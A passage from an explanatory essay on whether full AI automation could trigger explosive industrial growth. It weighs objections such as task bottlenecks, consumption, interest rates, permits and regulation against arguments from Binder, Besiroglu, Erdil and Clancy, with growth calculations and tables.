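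Besiroglu replies that AI could speed up automation because one system can learn many jobs, whereas earlier machines each replaced a small part of production. He also thinks output could rise 10- to 100-fold even if people had to keep doing a quarter of all tasks.

That estimate is too high for the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti use. In their model, if people do every task at the start and freed workers can change jobs, the gain is 4^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is about sevenfold. A tenfold gain requires an elasticity of 0.4, and a 100-fold gain requires 0.7. The elasticity therefore matters while people still do a large share of tasks.

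Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI. Crops, for example, need time to grow. Many jobs have no written record for a machine to learn from, so a robot might have to learn them as slowly as a human apprentice. People may prefer human teachers and musicians, and law firms or advertisers might use AI mostly to cancel out one another's efforts. Clancy thinks these bottlenecks together would probably prevent explosive growth, but doesn't claim that any one of them would do so alone.

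Most of these examples matter more for GDP than for heavy industry, which doesn't need musicians or advertisers. Binder's calculation also assumes no research, so the growth it describes wouldn't slow if ideas became harder to find. Slow learning on the job would affect factories, but robots could share what they learned. The bottlenecks on Clancy's list that matter most for an industrial explosion are therefore legal ones, including planning permission, environmental reviews and professional licences.

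### Who would buy the output?

In an economy that builds factories as fast as it can, factories sell most of their output to other factories. A steelworks sells to a machine-tool maker, which sells to another steelworks. As long as investors want more capital, this can continue without consumers buying much more than they do now. But investors have to expect that someone will eventually want what the factories make.

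Lack of demand is unlikely to slow the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so output could double at least 3.3 times before people run out of familiar things to want. Governments could also buy almost unlimited numbers of weapons.

If robots replace most workers and a few owners keep the profits, billions of people could want goods, such as houses, that they can't afford. This would change what the factories made but wouldn't necessarily slow them down, because the owners could reinvest the profits or build for themselves.

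Consumption slows growth because output that goes to households can't be used to build new factories. In a simple model, the growth rate is proportional to the share of output that people reinvest after replacing worn-out equipment. An economy that would double in 10 months with full reinvestment takes 20 months if people consume half its output, which matches Binder's figure above. If they consume three-quarters, it takes 40 months. In Binder's example, consumption also doubles every 20 months, so people would soon be far richer even while reinvesting half the output.

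Consumption matters less at the start. In the changeover model described earlier, saving only 30 per cent of output would delay the first doubling of energy production from about four years to a little over five.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much people would have to save for the economy to grow by 30 per cent a year. In their model, people divide their savings between ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth reaches 30 per cent if the cost of one AI worker is below

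$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that people save. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing hardware to match one worker costs about $15,000, which means that people would have to save 20 per cent. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and East Asian countries considerably more. If people saved only 10 per cent, the AI worker would have to cost less than about $5,600. This doesn't include a robot body, and growth of 30 per cent a year doubles the economy only every 2.6 years.

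Binder thinks countries and companies would reinvest most of their output to keep up with their rivals. Suppose two countries start with equal industry. One reinvests all its output and doubles its industry every ten months, while the other reinvests half and doubles every 20 months. After five years, the first has eight times as much industry as the second. Few governments would accept being that far behind in weapons production, though a cautious one might accept it in living standards.

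Competition might not last, though. A country that was already far ahead could consume more without losing its lead, and rivals could agree to limit their build-up. People who fear a war or a catastrophe also have less reason to save. Binder's models take the saving rate as an input, so they can't predict what it would be.

### Would high interest rates choke off investment?

Fast growth would certainly push interest rates very high, but high rates alone wouldn't make investment unprofitable, because a borrower could pay the interest out of a new machine's output.

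What matters is whether the high rate persuades people to save. Economists often answer this with the Ramsey rule:

growth rate = (interest rate − impatience) / θ.

Impatience is how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait for it. The parameter θ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When their consumption doubles, they value an extra dollar half as much if θ is 1 and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

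Suppose capital earns 83 per cent a year, the return at which an economy that reinvests everything doubles in ten months, and people discount future wellbeing by 3 per cent a year.

| θ | Share of output reinvested | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 2 | 48% | 0.40 | 21 months |
| 4 | 24% | 0.20 | 3.5 years |

Growth varies fourfold across the rows even though the interest rate is 83 per cent in all of them, so a high interest rate is compatible with very fast growth. If people expect to be much richer soon, they may prefer to consume more now, and that preference slows growth in the lower rows. It is the same limit as consumption, so a forecast that subtracts both counts it twice.

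The rule describes a typical household, but a few companies or governments might own most of the machines. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI could concentrate wealth among people who save a large share of their income, which would move the economy towards the top row.

High interest rates would hurt families seeking mortgages and governments refinancing debt, because they would have to compete with robot factories for funds. Projects that take many years to pay off, such as mines, would become hard to finance. Binder also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid consumers for machinery and construction workers. Many people might therefore be worse off before they benefit from the boom, which could turn some voters against it.

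### Permits, local opposition and slow adoption

Local opposition has already delayed or stopped some data-centre projects in the United States, and some local governments have temporarily banned new ones. Opponents often worry about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

An industrial explosion would provoke much more opposition, because it would need new mines, smelters, power lines and factories as well as data centres. That opposition could push some projects to places with worse power supplies or transport and delay others by months or years, but it couldn't stop construction everywhere.

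Liability could slow growth even where the law allows construction. A company that has to pay for any accident its robots cause may keep human inspectors on site or wait for an insurer to approve each new design. It might drop these precautions as evidence of safety builds up, but collecting that evidence takes time.

In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect changes in people and organisations to determine how quickly it has effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks, which include much of management.

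Past technologies give some support to the view that growth would stay slow. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, showed that they could work.

Binder replies that companies could hire AI workers much as they hire skilled employees, without rebuilding everything around a new machine. Generative AI has also spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so Binder considers a few years of slow adoption negligible by comparison.

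New companies with no human staff would have even less to reorganise. But they would still need land, electricity, permits and customers, most of which would come from institutions that people run. A delay of a few years may barely change a forecast for the century, but it matters a great deal in a flash economy. If adoption took five years, governments could see it happening and change the rules.

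### Would some country say yes?

Regulation could do more than delay an industrial explosion if every important country imposed it, but Binder doubts that such restrictions would last. If one American state banned robot factories, the builders would move to another. If the United States banned them and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. The temptation would never fade, and Binder expects that some country would eventually allow it.

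A simple calculation supports part of this argument. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's industry doubled its industry every year, it would match the rest of today's world in 6.6 years. If it doubled every two weeks, it would take about 13 weeks. So one determined country could be enough, if it had the energy and materials and nobody intervened.

At the yearly rate, other countries would have more than six years to notice and respond. They could join in, as Binder expects, but they could also refuse to supply the country. A small country could not easily replace a supplier such as ASML, which makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Governments can also act quickly. Binder mentions that the American government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release.

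Besiroglu argues that controls on AI become harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper. He estimates that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60 per cent a year. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. Governments would then need surveillance on an enormous scale to stop people from training one.

This argument is stronger for software than for factories, because a steelworks or a thousand square kilometres of solar panels can't be hidden the way a computer program can. Even a government that had lost control of AI software could refuse planning permission, cut off the electricity or tax the machines. But it would have to be willing to fall behind any rivals that kept growing.

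Ordinary people might also lose their influence over the decision. Binder points out that governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and that robots could replace both. Besiroglu adds that AI could help rulers suppress protests, and that owners could put data centres far from cities. Clancy objects that these arguments assume that AI is already very powerful. If the bottlenecks keep AI weaker than that, voters and regulators keep their power. The rules that exist before full automation therefore matter most.

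### Which objections would survive full automation?

Only some of the objections would still apply if machines could do every task in industry. The table shows how each would affect an economy that could otherwise double every year.

| Objection | Does it accept full automation? | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over human tasks gradually | Not for decades | About 13 per cent a year in 2040, even in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario |
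| People must keep one in twenty of the tasks they do now | No | Stops growth after 4.3 doublings |
| People consume half of the output | Yes | Doubling every two years |
| Interest rates rise | Yes | None beyond the effect of lower saving |
| Permits, local opposition and slow adoption | Yes | Delay the start, and slow later growth if every new plant needs approval |
| All major countries restrict the build-out | Yes | Could prevent it for as long as they cooperate |

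The first two are the most serious, because all the fast estimates depend on the assumption they challenge. Binder's input-output tables are little help in predicting how fast the economy will grow if important industrial jobs still need people. If machines can do all of those jobs, consumption and interest rates might make the doubling time two to four times longer, but they would not slow growth back to 3 per cent a year.

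Unlike human tasks and demand, regulation limits growth only if governments choose to use it that way. Erdil and Besiroglu think it could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting cooperation among countries and control over many separate groups. Preventing explosive growth permanently would therefore be difficult, but delaying it by several years would take much less agreement.

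None of this shows how likely an industrial explosion is. The reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder made that criticism, and it also applies to the replies in this section. One country could permit the build-out and owners could reinvest everything, but that doesn't mean they will.

Most published probabilities are for growth slower than doubling every year. Erdil and Besiroglu gave about even odds that, by 2100, widespread automation would be followed by growth of at least 30 per cent a year. By the end of the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu thought any probability from 25 to 75 per cent was reasonable for growth of about 20 per cent a year, assuming that AI could do most human work. Clancy gave the same event a 10 to 20 per cent chance, with most of that probability on the lowest qualifying growth rates. An economy growing by 20 per cent a year doubles in just under four years,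 so the chance of doubling every year must be lower than any of these figures.
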